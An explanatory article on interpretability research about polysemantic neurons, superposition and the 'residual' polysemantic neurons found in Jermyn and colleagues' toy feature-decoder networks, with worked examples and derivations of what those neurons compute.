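# What the remaining polysemantic neurons do in mostly interpretable neural networks

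## Neurons with one meaning, neurons with many, and the ones left over

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron turns a list of numbers from the layer below into a single number, using weights learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from these computations. This would be easiest if every neuron represented one recognisable thing. Some do, such as the neurons for curves in image classifiers and for French in language models. Others respond to several things with no apparent connection. In some networks, most neurons have a single clear meaning but a few still respond to several things, and it is not obvious what those neurons contribute.

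### What a neuron computes

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and adding the bias gives 0.5. The neuron then applies an activation function. The simplest common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here the ReLU keeps the 0.5, which is the neuron's activation. If the inputs are 0.5 and 1, the total is −1, so the activation is zero. The bias therefore sets a threshold, and this neuron's activation is zero unless its weighted sum exceeds 1.

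The activation is then multiplied by each of the neuron's output weights. If these are 3 and −2, an activation of 0.5 adds 1.5 to one unit of the next layer and subtracts 1 from another. The output weights therefore determine how a neuron affects the next layer when its input weights and bias make it active.

### One meaning or several

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the text is in French". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restrict the word to properties that most people would recognise. This is convenient but may be too narrow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that a network can use a concept that people have no word for, so a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things might be tracking a single property that nobody has named.

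A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The image classifier InceptionV1 has both. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of its neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Rotating an image that activates one of these neurons gradually turns that neuron off and turns on the neuron for the next orientation. Another neuron in the network, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron that responds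 to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections.

Language models have neurons of both kinds too. Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of openly available models, and found neurons that are active almost only on French text. They also found a neuron in the smallest model that fires on the last word of "prime factors", on "International Coven" and on many other unrelated phrases. Later models also have polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026), a paper on explaining them, sorts the text that activates one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B into several well-separated clusters of meaning.

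Telling the two kinds of neuron apart is harder than the definitions suggest. When the researchers ranked examples for the "prime factors" neuron from 10 billion tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads), 16 of the 20 strongest came from German words with the same opening letters. Those examples alone would suggest that the neuron responds only to a German word fragment. No search can rule out a very rare second feature in the French neuron, which does fire on French names in text in other languages. Automatic scoring can also overcount meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that, in a test on words with more than one sense, about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form and did not involve a truly different concept.

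### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for why a network mixes features is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Each feature has a direction in that space, and the arrow extends further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present. Two features can sit at right angles in two dimensions, but a third has to overlap with at least one of them.

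*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between neighbours. Features A, B and C then have directions such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read out a feature, the network multiplies its activation vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. When only A is present, at full strength, the activation vector is (1, 0), so the readout is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The two negative values are interference, a false signal that A produces in the readouts of absent features. A ReLU on each readout sets them to zero.

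| Present at full strength | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reproduces a feature perfectly when it is present alone and at half strength when one other is present. When all three are present, they cancel out. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how rare the features are. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, then about 95% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the losses in the lower rows hardly matter. The scheme also needs the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

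The triangle is a lucky case because all its interference is negative. Suppose instead that B points partly towards A, with A at (1, 0), B at (0.28, 0.96) and C at (−0.6, −0.8). When only A is present, the readouts are 1, 0.28 and −0.6. The ReLU sets C's readout to 0 but leaves the false 0.28 for B. Adding a bias of −0.28 to every readout changes them to 0.72, 0 and −0.88, so only A's is nonzero after the ReLU. A later weight of 1/0.72, or about 1.39, restores A's value to 1.

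The negative bias that removes interference also weakens the readout of features that are only partly present. If A is present at half strength, the bias lowers its readout from 0.5 to 0.22, and the larger weight raises it only to 0.31. If A's strength is below 0.28, its readout is zero. Elhage and colleagues saw the same combination in trained networks that packed five features into two dimensions as a pentagon, where neighbouring features do interfere positively. The networks learned slightly negative biases and larger weights to compensate.

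If a layer of neurons represents many more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But as Barez and colleagues stress, finding polysemantic neurons does not by itself show that superposition caused them, and superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### The neurons that remain

A leftover neuron is a polysemantic neuron in a network whose other neurons are largely monosemantic. The literature calls it a "residual polysemantic neuron", a term Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger introduced in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022). They trained small networks to recover features from a compressed input and found that even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of neurons that fired for most features. "Residual" here means "remaining" and does not refer to the residual stream, a part of language models described below.

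There are three possible explanations for a leftover neuron. It might be an unused by-product of training that could be removed with little effect. This is plausible, because Jermyn and colleagues also found a group of neurons with weights so small that they contributed little to the output, and could not determine their purpose. Or the neuron might store several features because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own, which is called superposition. Or it might do one job that concerns all features at once, in which case a long, accurate list of the features that activate it would not explain what it does. Jermyn and colleagues favour this last explanation for their own networks, where they found that the leftover neurons mainly adjust how confident the outputs are.

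The explanations predict different results when a neuron is removed or the layer is widened. If the neuron is unused, removing it should change nothing. If it stores a handful of features, removing it should damage the network's handling of only those features, and a wider layer should contain fewer such neurons because it has more room. If it does a general job, removing it should shift many outputs in a similar way, and such neurons may remain in a wider layer.

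### Removing a neuron, and what removal can show

Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation at zero or at its average to see what changes. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8% on average, while other text was almost unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. This small effect need not mean that the neuron does nothing, because the larger model has roughly 524,000 neurons against 12,000, and others may carry the same signal.

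The result also depends on whether a neuron is set to zero or to its average. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers depend on and puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. The neuron can then look vital because of its constant contribution. Setting it to 5 removes only the small variation, so this test misses the constant contribution entirely.

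Ablating a neuron measures its effect on the output, whereas records of its activations show which inputs it responds to. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. They interpret its role as promoting "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation reveals alone. Across several language models, they found that descriptions based on activating inputs were generally better than output-based ones at predicting when a unit fires, but worse at capturing its effect on the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) likewise concludes that an ideal explanation would cover both.

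This affects how polysemanticity is defined. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the behaviour associated with both. Gurnee and colleagues require only that it activates for several unrelated features. The looser definition suits leftover neurons better because it leaves open whether a neuron that fires for many features affects the behaviour associated with each.

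### Where neurons sit in a language model

Most current language models are transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each token separately, and they contain the neurons. In the notation of Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, an MLP layer that receives a vector x computes

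MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out.

This is the two-input neuron from above, repeated many times. Each row of W_in holds one neuron's input weights, b_in holds the biases, σ is the activation function (often a smooth variant of the ReLU), and each column of W_out holds one neuron's output weights. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons may have meanings of their own. No operation singles out the residual stream's coordinates in this way, so there is less reason to expect one coordinate to match one feature.

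LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer uses it, and again at the end of the network. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. (A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the average.) Because every entry is divided by the same number, changing some entries can change the normalized values of the others. Ignoring the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm turns (2, −2, 0, 0) into (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). If a neuron adds (0, 0, 2, −2) to the original vector, LayerNorm's output becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). The first two entries are now smaller in magnitude, although the neuron added nothing to them.

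After the final LayerNorm, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this matrix gives a quick estimate of which tokens the neuron promotes. Using this method, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons active on sentence-ending punctuation raise the scores of most capitalised words. The estimate leaves out any effect a neuron has through changing LayerNorm's divisor.

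The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. Halving the logits gives a flatter distribution of 51%, 31% and 19%, with the same token still most likely. Entropy measures this flatness. It is the negative of the sum of each probability times its logarithm. With natural logarithms, halving the logits raises it from 0.83 to 1.02, against a maximum of 1.10 when all three tokens are equally likely.

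### Two meanings of confidence

A language model's confidence is how concentrated its next-token probabilities are, so low entropy means high confidence. A confident model can still be wrong, for example by putting 99% of the probability on the wrong token.

The toy network outputs an estimated strength for each feature rather than probabilities, so confidence here means how far an output is shrunk towards zero because the feature may be absent. Suppose a readout for B shows 0.28. Half the time B is present at that strength, and the other half B is absent and the reading is interference from A. Training penalises squared error, which is smallest on average when the output is midway between 0.28 and 0, at 0.14. Halving the toy network's output therefore changes its answer for B's strength, whereas a language model with halved logits still ranks the same token first.

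## A toy network in which a fixed band of neurons stays polysemantic

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so any claim that one of its neurons is monosemantic is provisional. Jermyn and colleagues avoided this problem by using features they had defined. Their main network, a feature decoder, receives a compressed version of 512 known features and has to recover the strength of each. It has 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, so no neuron needs to represent more than one. Yet even the most monosemantic of these networks still had 65 neurons that responded to many features.

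### The feature decoder

Each training example is a list of 512 numbers, f, with one entry per feature. Each feature has a 1 in 64 chance of being present. If it is present, its entry is a random number between 0 and 1; otherwise it is 0. An example therefore contains eight features on average. Jermyn and colleagues chose these settings to imitate language, which has many possible features, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage. They also trained networks in which some features were far more common than others, with similar results.

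A fixed matrix of random numbers, P, then compresses the 512 numbers into 64. Each column of P is one feature's direction. With 512 directions in 64 dimensions, the features are in superposition before they reach the network, whose task is to separate them again:

x = P f

h = ReLU(W_in x + b)

y = W_out h

Here x is the input of 64 numbers, h holds the activations of the 1,024 neurons, and y holds the 512 estimated strengths. The output layer has no bias, so every output is zero when no neuron is active. Training minimises the squared error, ‖f − y‖², on new random examples at every step, so the network cannot succeed by memorising. The separate output layer lets the researchers change the number of neurons without changing the number of inputs or features.

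To score a neuron, they present each feature alone at full strength and record the neuron's activation. If h_i(F_j) is the activation of neuron i when only feature j is present, the neuron's monosemanticity ratio is

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j))).

This is the neuron's strongest response divided by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. The constant δ, 10⁻¹⁰, prevents division by zero. A neuron that fires for only one feature has a ratio of 1. If it fires equally for two features and no others, the ratio is 0.5, and if it fires equally for all 512, the ratio is 1/512, or about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if its ratio exceeds 0.999, which means all the other features together account for less than a thousandth of its total response. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary.

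A neuron that stays silent for every feature has a ratio of 0, lower than that of a neuron that fires for all of them. A low ratio alone therefore cannot distinguish a highly polysemantic neuron from an unused one, so the researchers also examined each neuron's bias and weights.

### The same loss with very different neurons

The first set of networks started with biases near zero and differed only in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. All the networks reached practically the same loss (the average error that training minimises), with at most a slight advantage for higher learning rates, but their neurons were very different. Low learning rates produced many polysemantic neurons, most of which fired for most features. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four features had neurons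 with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999.

A shortage of neurons cannot explain the polysemantic solutions, because every network in this set had 1,024 neurons for 512 features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes other small models in which random starting weights assign several features to one neuron even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. That mechanism might contribute here, but it does not obviously produce neurons that fire for most of the 512 features. Jermyn and colleagues tried reordering these neurons, fixing their activations and presenting several features at once, but did not find the algorithm behind them.

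They do not explain why the learning rate matters either, though work on simpler networks has found similar effects. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022), Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues trained a small classifier to report the sign of one nonzero number hidden among 200 noisy ones. A negative bias helps with this task because it silences neurons that receive only noise. The bias barely moved from zero when the learning rate was below about 0.0006, but became clearly negative above that value. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), neurons stayed close to their random starting weights when the learning rate was small, but clustered around the few directions that mattered for the task when it was large.

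These parallels are not an explanation. Ahn and colleagues used plain gradient descent and a classification loss, whereas the feature decoder was trained with LAMB, a more elaborate optimiser, and a squared-error loss. In both cases, though, larger steps led to the negative biases that separate signals from noise.

Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that the clean and polysemantic solutions are separate minima of the loss. If a network could move between them without raising its loss, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off. The number did not drift when all features were equally common. It kept rising when some features were much rarer than others, but the researchers attribute this to the network still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss. They did not directly test whether such a move is possible.

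### Steering training with a negative bias

In the first set of networks, monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had moderately positive ones. This suggested that starting training with negative biases could produce monosemantic networks at any learning rate.

The researchers lower all the starting biases by 1. With the random starting weights, a neuron's weighted sum is typically about the square root of the feature frequency, √(1/64) = 0.125. Adding a bias of about −1 makes the total negative, so no neuron fires. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the output, so training cannot improve them.

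They solve it by applying weight decay only to the biases, which moves each bias a little closer to zero at every step. Eventually some inputs produce sums large enough to activate a neuron, and ordinary training begins to adjust its weights. The biases are still fairly negative, so a neuron fires only when the input matches its weights unusually well. This probably favours neurons that specialise in one feature, although the experiments do not isolate the reason. The researchers turn the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network minimises only the squared error.

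With this procedure, networks trained at very different learning rates all became highly monosemantic, with loss comparable to or slightly better than before. The exact starting bias mattered little as long as it was more negative than about −√ε, where ε is the feature frequency. In that range, 30% to 50% of the neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. With less negative starting biases, the number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly. Networks with the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, were more sensitive to the starting bias and worked best when it was close to −1.

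A more standard way to encourage monosemantic neurons is L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the activations. Too weak a penalty leaves more polysemantic neurons, while too strong a penalty makes the outputs less accurate. The best network trained this way was about as monosemantic as one initialised with negative biases, but had a slightly higher loss. Decaying those negative biases too quickly also produces polysemantic neurons, and decaying them too slowly prolongs training.

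L1 regularisation changes what counts as a good solution, whereas the negative starting bias only changes which solution training reaches. This makes the bias-trained networks useful for studying the leftover neurons, because they have no activation penalty that might distort those neurons, and the decay stops long before training ends.

### The neurons that remain

Each bias-trained network with 64 inputs had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases, at every learning rate tested. These were the neurons that remained polysemantic. When Jermyn and colleagues changed the number of inputs, the size of this group changed with it:

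| Inputs to the network | Leftover neurons |
|---|---|
| 32 | 33 |
| 64 | 65 |
| 128 | 130 |

For the networks with 32 and 128 inputs, the researchers counted neurons whose bias was above 0.05 instead of checking the features one by one. They explain the close match between the counts and the number of inputs by proposing that the leftover neurons together apply a nearly linear correction to the outputs, since a linear function of 64 inputs has at most 64 independent directions. They do not know why the counts are slightly larger than the number of inputs.

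The counts also make it unlikely that these neurons store features that don't fit elsewhere in the network. The 512 features overlap more with 32 inputs than with 64, so they are harder to recover. If these neurons handled features that the rest of the layer couldn't separate, we would expect more of them with 32 inputs, but there were roughly half as many.

The 65 leftover neurons make up 6% of the layer. Since at most about half of the neurons are monosemantic, a large share belongs to neither group. Many of these are the neurons with very small weights mentioned earlier, which have biases close to zero and no known purpose. They are more likely than the 65 to be a useless by-product of training. The network trained at the highest learning rate, 0.03, also had neurons that had large negative biases and rarely fired, even when several features were present. The researchers concluded that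 the network did not use them. No other learning rate produced such neurons, so they may not be typical.

### What the clean neurons compute

Jermyn and colleagues tested what a monosemantic neuron contributes by gradually raising one feature's strength from 0 to 1 and recording the output for that feature. They separated the contribution of neurons with negative biases, which are mostly monosemantic, from that of neurons with positive biases.

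For a feature with one monosemantic neuron, the clean part of the output stays at zero until the feature's strength reaches about 0.4, because most weaker signals are interference. It then rises in a straight line, approaching the true strength but staying slightly below it, because even a fairly strong signal might be interference.

A single ReLU neuron can put only one bend in the graph of output against feature strength. Suppose its contribution is zero up to a strength of 0.4 and then rises with a slope of 1.6. The output is 0.64 at a strength of 0.8 and 0.96 at a strength of 1. The output of 0.64 is too low, since a signal of 0.8 is almost certainly real. A steeper slope would correct it but would make the output too high at full strength.

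A second neuron solves this by adding another bend. Suppose the first neuron's slope is 1.9, and a second neuron with a threshold of 0.8 subtracts 0.9 times the signal's excess over that threshold. A signal of 0.8 then gives an output of 0.76, and a signal of 1 gives 0.96. Networks with two neurons for a feature produce a curve of this shape, which is zero for weak signals, rises steeply for intermediate ones and follows the true strength closely for strong ones. The second neuron therefore lets the network adjust more precisely how far it shrinks an output, rather than just duplicating the first.

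A rough calculation shows why the first threshold is near 0.4. Suppose every column of P has length 1. (Any other shared length gives the same result once the readout is rescaled.) Reading out feature i along its own column, p_i, gives

readout_i = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (p_i · p_j) f_j.

The sum is the interference. Shi and colleagues give the same decomposition for any linear readout. They also report that when directions are spread roughly evenly through a space, their squared overlap averages 1 divided by the number of dimensions, here 1/64. The squared strength of a present feature averages 1/3, because strengths are uniform between 0 and 1. With eight features present and overlaps of random sign, the typical size of the interference is

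√(8 × 1/3 × 1/64) ≈ 0.20.

For networks trained on features that were present only once in 256 examples, the average number present falls from eight to two, and the same formula gives about 0.10. The thresholds that Jermyn and colleagues observed fell as well, though less sharply:

| Feature frequency | Estimated interference | First threshold | Second bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.20 | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |
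| 1/256 | 0.10 | about 0.3 | about 0.6 |

The threshold is twice the typical interference in the first network and three times in the second. This is as expected, since a rarer feature needs stronger evidence before it is more likely to be present than absent. If the interference follows a bell curve, the feature is present only about 5% of the time when the readout is 0.4 in the first network, and about 7% of the time when it is 0.3 in the second. Both thresholds are near the point where the feature's presence first becomes a serious possibility. At a readout of 0.8 in the first network, the feature is present about 94% of the time, which fits the second bend.

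The fit is worse for the second bend in the network with rarer features. The bell curve implies that a readout of 0.5 is already almost certainly real, but the observed bend is near 0.6. With only two features present on average, one unusually large overlap can dominate the interference, so a bell curve underestimates how often large false readings occur. The network also need not read each feature along its own column of P, and better input weights could reduce the interference. The calculation explains the approximate size of the thresholds but not their exact values.

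### Narrower layers, denser features and a harder task

The clean solution has the clearest advantage when there are more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons but kept the 512 features and 64 inputs fixed. They compared networks whose biases started negative, which became cleaner, with networks whose biases started near zero. The two kinds had indistinguishable losses with 16 to 128 neurons. The cleaner networks performed slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and better with more than 512.

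They tentatively suggest that polysemanticity helps a network compensate for having too few neurons. But the negative starting bias made a large fraction of neurons monosemantic even in layers with fewer than 512 neurons. The fraction was highest at one neuron per feature and declined in wider layers, although the number of monosemantic neurons kept growing. Longer training might have raised the fraction in the widest networks.

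Wider layers also require more computation. The researchers tried to reduce it by removing random connections, but this raised the loss so much that an ordinary, fully connected network performed better with the same amount of computation.

Making features more common also reduces the number of monosemantic neurons. The decline begins when an average example contains about 16 features, a quarter of the number of inputs, and almost no monosemantic neurons remain when the average is about 128. Between these points, the polysemantic neurons gradually become more numerous and more active. Jermyn and colleagues relate this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. When too many features are present for the number of inputs, exact recovery is impossible and a network can only approximate the features.

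The theory gives only a rough guide to where this should happen, because its guarantees are for decoders unlike a single layer of ReLU neurons. As Shi and colleagues explain, the most favourable guarantees apply to decoders that solve a new optimisation problem for every input. A single linear map that recovers every combination of features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as the square of the number of features present at once.

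When features are very rare, the biases decay most of the way to zero before the network has learned much, and more neurons end up polysemantic. Slower decay and longer training help.

Jermyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other tasks. In one, the network received features compressed by P and had to output the same features compressed by a different random matrix, Q. It still developed roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature, although none of its outputs represented just one feature. Monosemantic neurons therefore do not depend on a separate output for each feature.

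The other task was to recover the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. The more monosemantic networks had a lower loss on this task, so the different solutions were no longer equally good. A starting bias of −1 did not guarantee a clean network on its own, and training also needed a high learning rate or slower decay. The researchers suspect that this harder task takes longer to learn, so the biases leave the useful range too early. They did not analyse the remaining polysemantic neurons in either task, and it is unknown whether those neurons do the same job as in the feature decoder.

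Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or harm performance outside such toy tasks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, cites one paper in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity increased with a model's capacity.

### More features than neurons

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the main experiments assume conditions that are unlikely in real networks. The feature decoder has twice as many neurons as features, whereas an MLP layer in a language model probably has far fewer neurons than there are features in natural language. *Towards monosemanticity* supports this concern. In that paper, Anthropic researchers decomposed the activity of a 512-neuron layer in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. The exact number is uncertain, since Shi and colleagues warn that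 such methods can split one feature of the network into several, but the count would have to be greatly inflated for the layer to have a neuron for each feature.

Jermyn agreed that real networks probably have more features than neurons. He suggested that it might still be possible to give them more neurons than *important* features, if sparse connections or gating (switching on only part of a layer for each input) kept the extra computation small enough. Randomly removing connections had failed, but he reported better preliminary results from repeatedly pruning the smallest weights and adding new connections elsewhere. He also pointed out that the toy networks with fewer neurons than features gave some features their own neurons and represented others polysemantically, instead of leaving out every feature that did not fit.

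In such a layer, some leftover neurons could store several features while others adjust all the outputs. Jermyn and colleagues worked out what the leftover neurons do only in networks with neurons to spare, where no neuron needs to store several features.

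## What the leftover neurons of the toy network compute

Jermyn and colleagues studied the 65 leftover neurons of the feature decoder as a group. Together, these neurons raise each output almost linearly with the strength of its feature. Jermyn and colleagues interpret this as a small correction for the chance that a weak feature is real. The same weights also fit a second interpretation, in which the leftover neurons copy the part of the answer that the input already determines, and the clean neurons infer the rest.

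### Splitting the network by the sign of the bias

The researchers used the same split that isolated the clean neurons' contribution, but examined the group with positive biases, which contains the leftover neurons. Because the output layer only adds up contributions and has no bias, the network's output is exactly the sum of the two groups' contributions. Subtracting one group's contribution from the output is therefore the same as deleting that group.

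For most features, the leftover neurons' contribution to the feature's own output started near zero (below 0.005) and rose with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16 as the feature became stronger. Along any one line, the slope typically varied by less than 0.01.

Each ReLU neuron can add one bend to the line, so the line could have up to 65 bends. It has almost none, which suggests that most of the leftover neurons stay active at every strength tested and therefore behave like linear neurons.

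### The map from features to outputs

If all the leftover neurons stay active, a single matrix describes their combined effect. Let U be their input weights and V their output weights. The matrix

A = V U P

first compresses the 512 features into 64 inputs, then applies the weights into and out of the leftover neurons. It leaves out the biases and the ReLU. The entry in row j and column i is the change in output j when feature i rises by 1, so the diagonal entries are the slopes described above.

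Jermyn and colleagues calculated this matrix for one trained network and found that it was very nearly a low-rank approximation of the identity. The identity matrix would return all 512 strengths unchanged. No linear map can do that here because the features have to pass through 64 numbers, so it can preserve at most 64 independent directions in the 512-dimensional space of features.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a particular set of perpendicular directions. The singular values of A were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03, so the leftover neurons pass on some directions at almost exactly full strength and remove the others.

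The triangle of three features in two dimensions gives a version small enough to write out. If P has the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the best low-rank copy of the identity is

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Output B | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Output C | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

This matrix preserves differences between features; for example, it maps (1, −1, 0) to itself. But it maps (1, 1, 1) to zero, because three equally strong features cancel out when P compresses them. Its singular values are 1, 1 and 0. If only A is present, at full strength, the outputs are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, whereas an exact copy would be 1, 0 and 0.

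### The confidence-tilt reading

Jermyn and colleagues believe that the leftover neurons mainly serve to raise each output slightly. The clean neurons ignore weak signals, which are mostly interference, but a weak signal occasionally comes from a real feature. Training penalises squared error, and *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) describes the estimate that minimises this error as an average over all possible explanations of the data, weighted by their probability. Since some of these explanations include the feature and none gives it a negative strength, the best output is slightly above zero. This kind of confidence differs from the kind that entropy neurons regulate in language models.

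Suppose one feature is present at a strength of 0.2 and all the others are absent. Its clean neuron has a threshold of about 0.4, so it contributes nothing. The leftover neurons contribute between 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018 and 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, with a midpoint of 0.025. At the midpoint, this reduces the squared error for that feature from 0.2² = 0.040 to 0.175² = 0.031.

The researchers also use this interpretation to explain why the slopes are similar. If every feature is equally common and needs the same adjustment, the neurons should adjust every output by about the same amount.

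The direction of the adjustment makes sense, but its size is harder to explain. If typical interference is about 0.20, the estimate used earlier for the clean neurons' thresholds, then when a feature's readout is 0.2, the feature is actually present only about 1% of the time. The best output based on that readout alone is about 0.003, roughly a ninth of what the leftover neurons contribute. The leftover neurons also lower an output when interference makes its readout negative, even though no feature has a negative strength.

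The singular values raise a related problem, because a need for similar slopes does not explain why they are so close to 1. Jermyn and colleagues say they would expect values near 1 from a linear model with similar slopes for all features. But if we multiplied all the output weights in V by 0.4, the slopes would be just as similar and the nonzero singular values would be about 0.4.

The next three derivations address the size of the slopes, the number of leftover neurons and the singular values. They are not in the paper by Jermyn and colleagues, and no one appears to have published a test of them on the trained networks.

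### Why the slopes are about one eighth

A matrix that keeps some directions unchanged and removes all the directions perpendicular to them is called an orthogonal projector. The sum of its diagonal entries equals the number of directions it keeps. A projector that keeps 64 directions in a space of 512 features therefore has an average diagonal entry of

64 / 512 = 0.125.

This is the midpoint of the observed range of slopes, 0.09 to 0.16. In the triangle, the same rule gives 2/3, the diagonal entry in the table.

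A matrix with singular values of 1 is not necessarily a projector. It could preserve length in 64 directions but rotate them, sending the signal for one feature to the outputs of others. This rotation would make its average diagonal entry smaller. With 64 singular values of at most 1.03, the average diagonal entry cannot exceed 0.129. The middle of the observed range is close to this maximum, so there can be little rotation.

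Such a projector also explains why the slopes differ. If the entries of P are drawn independently from a bell curve, the directions that survive compression form a random 64-dimensional subspace. The diagonal entries of the projector then have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and 95% of them lie between about 0.09 and 0.17, close to the range Jermyn and colleagues report for most features. The variation would come mainly from the lengths of P's columns. A feature with a longer column has more influence on the compressed input, so more of it survives in the linear copy. Anyone with the weights could check this by plotting each feature's slope against the length of its column.

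The confidence-tilt reading explains why the slopes should be similar, but not why they differ by almost a factor of two when all features are equally common.

### Why there is one neuron more than there are inputs

The positive biases may explain why there are 65 leftover neurons instead of 64, a detail that Jermyn and colleagues left open.

Consider a network with one input, x, which varies between −1 and 1, and suppose the output should equal x. A single ReLU neuron without a bias would replace all negative inputs with zero. A bias of 1 fixes this, because x + 1 is never negative, but it also adds an unwanted 1 to the output. The output layer has no bias that could subtract it again. A second neuron with the opposite input weight solves the problem:

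½ ReLU(x + 1) − ½ ReLU(−x + 1) = x.

For an input of 0.5, the two activations are 1.5 and 0.5, and half their difference is 0.5. For −0.5, the activations swap and the result is −0.5. The biases keep both neurons active and cancel in the output, so one input needs two neurons.

The same argument works with more inputs. Let b be the list of the leftover neurons' biases. While these neurons are all active, they contribute

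V(Ux + b) = VUx + Vb.

The first term is the linear function, and the second is a constant. When no feature is present, x is zero and the neurons with negative biases output zero, so the network's output is Vb. Vb should be zero, and Jermyn and colleagues found that its entries were below 0.005 in magnitude.

Suppose there are only d leftover neurons for d inputs. For VU to preserve d independent directions, the d columns of V must be independent. A weighted sum of independent columns is zero only if every weight is zero, so Vb = 0 would require every bias to be zero, and the neurons could not stay active for both positive and negative sums. With d + 1 neurons, the columns can span d dimensions and still sum to zero when multiplied by positive biases.

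We can also see this by treating the columns of V as vectors in d dimensions. They must span the space, and their sum, weighted by their positive biases, must be zero. Any point in the space is then a sum of positive multiples of these vectors. *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (2015) states that a set with this property needs at least d + 1 vectors. If no vector in the set is redundant, the number lies between d + 1 and 2d, according to a lemma in *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026).

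| Inputs | Fewest neurons | Most without redundancy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33 | 64 | 33 |
| 64 | 65 | 128 | 65 |
| 128 | 129 | 256 | 130 |

The two smaller networks have exactly the minimum number. The largest has 130, one more than necessary, which the argument allows but does not explain. The biases might cancel in two separate groups, each of which needs an extra neuron. Or the 0.05 cut-off for the bias might have let in a neuron that does something else.

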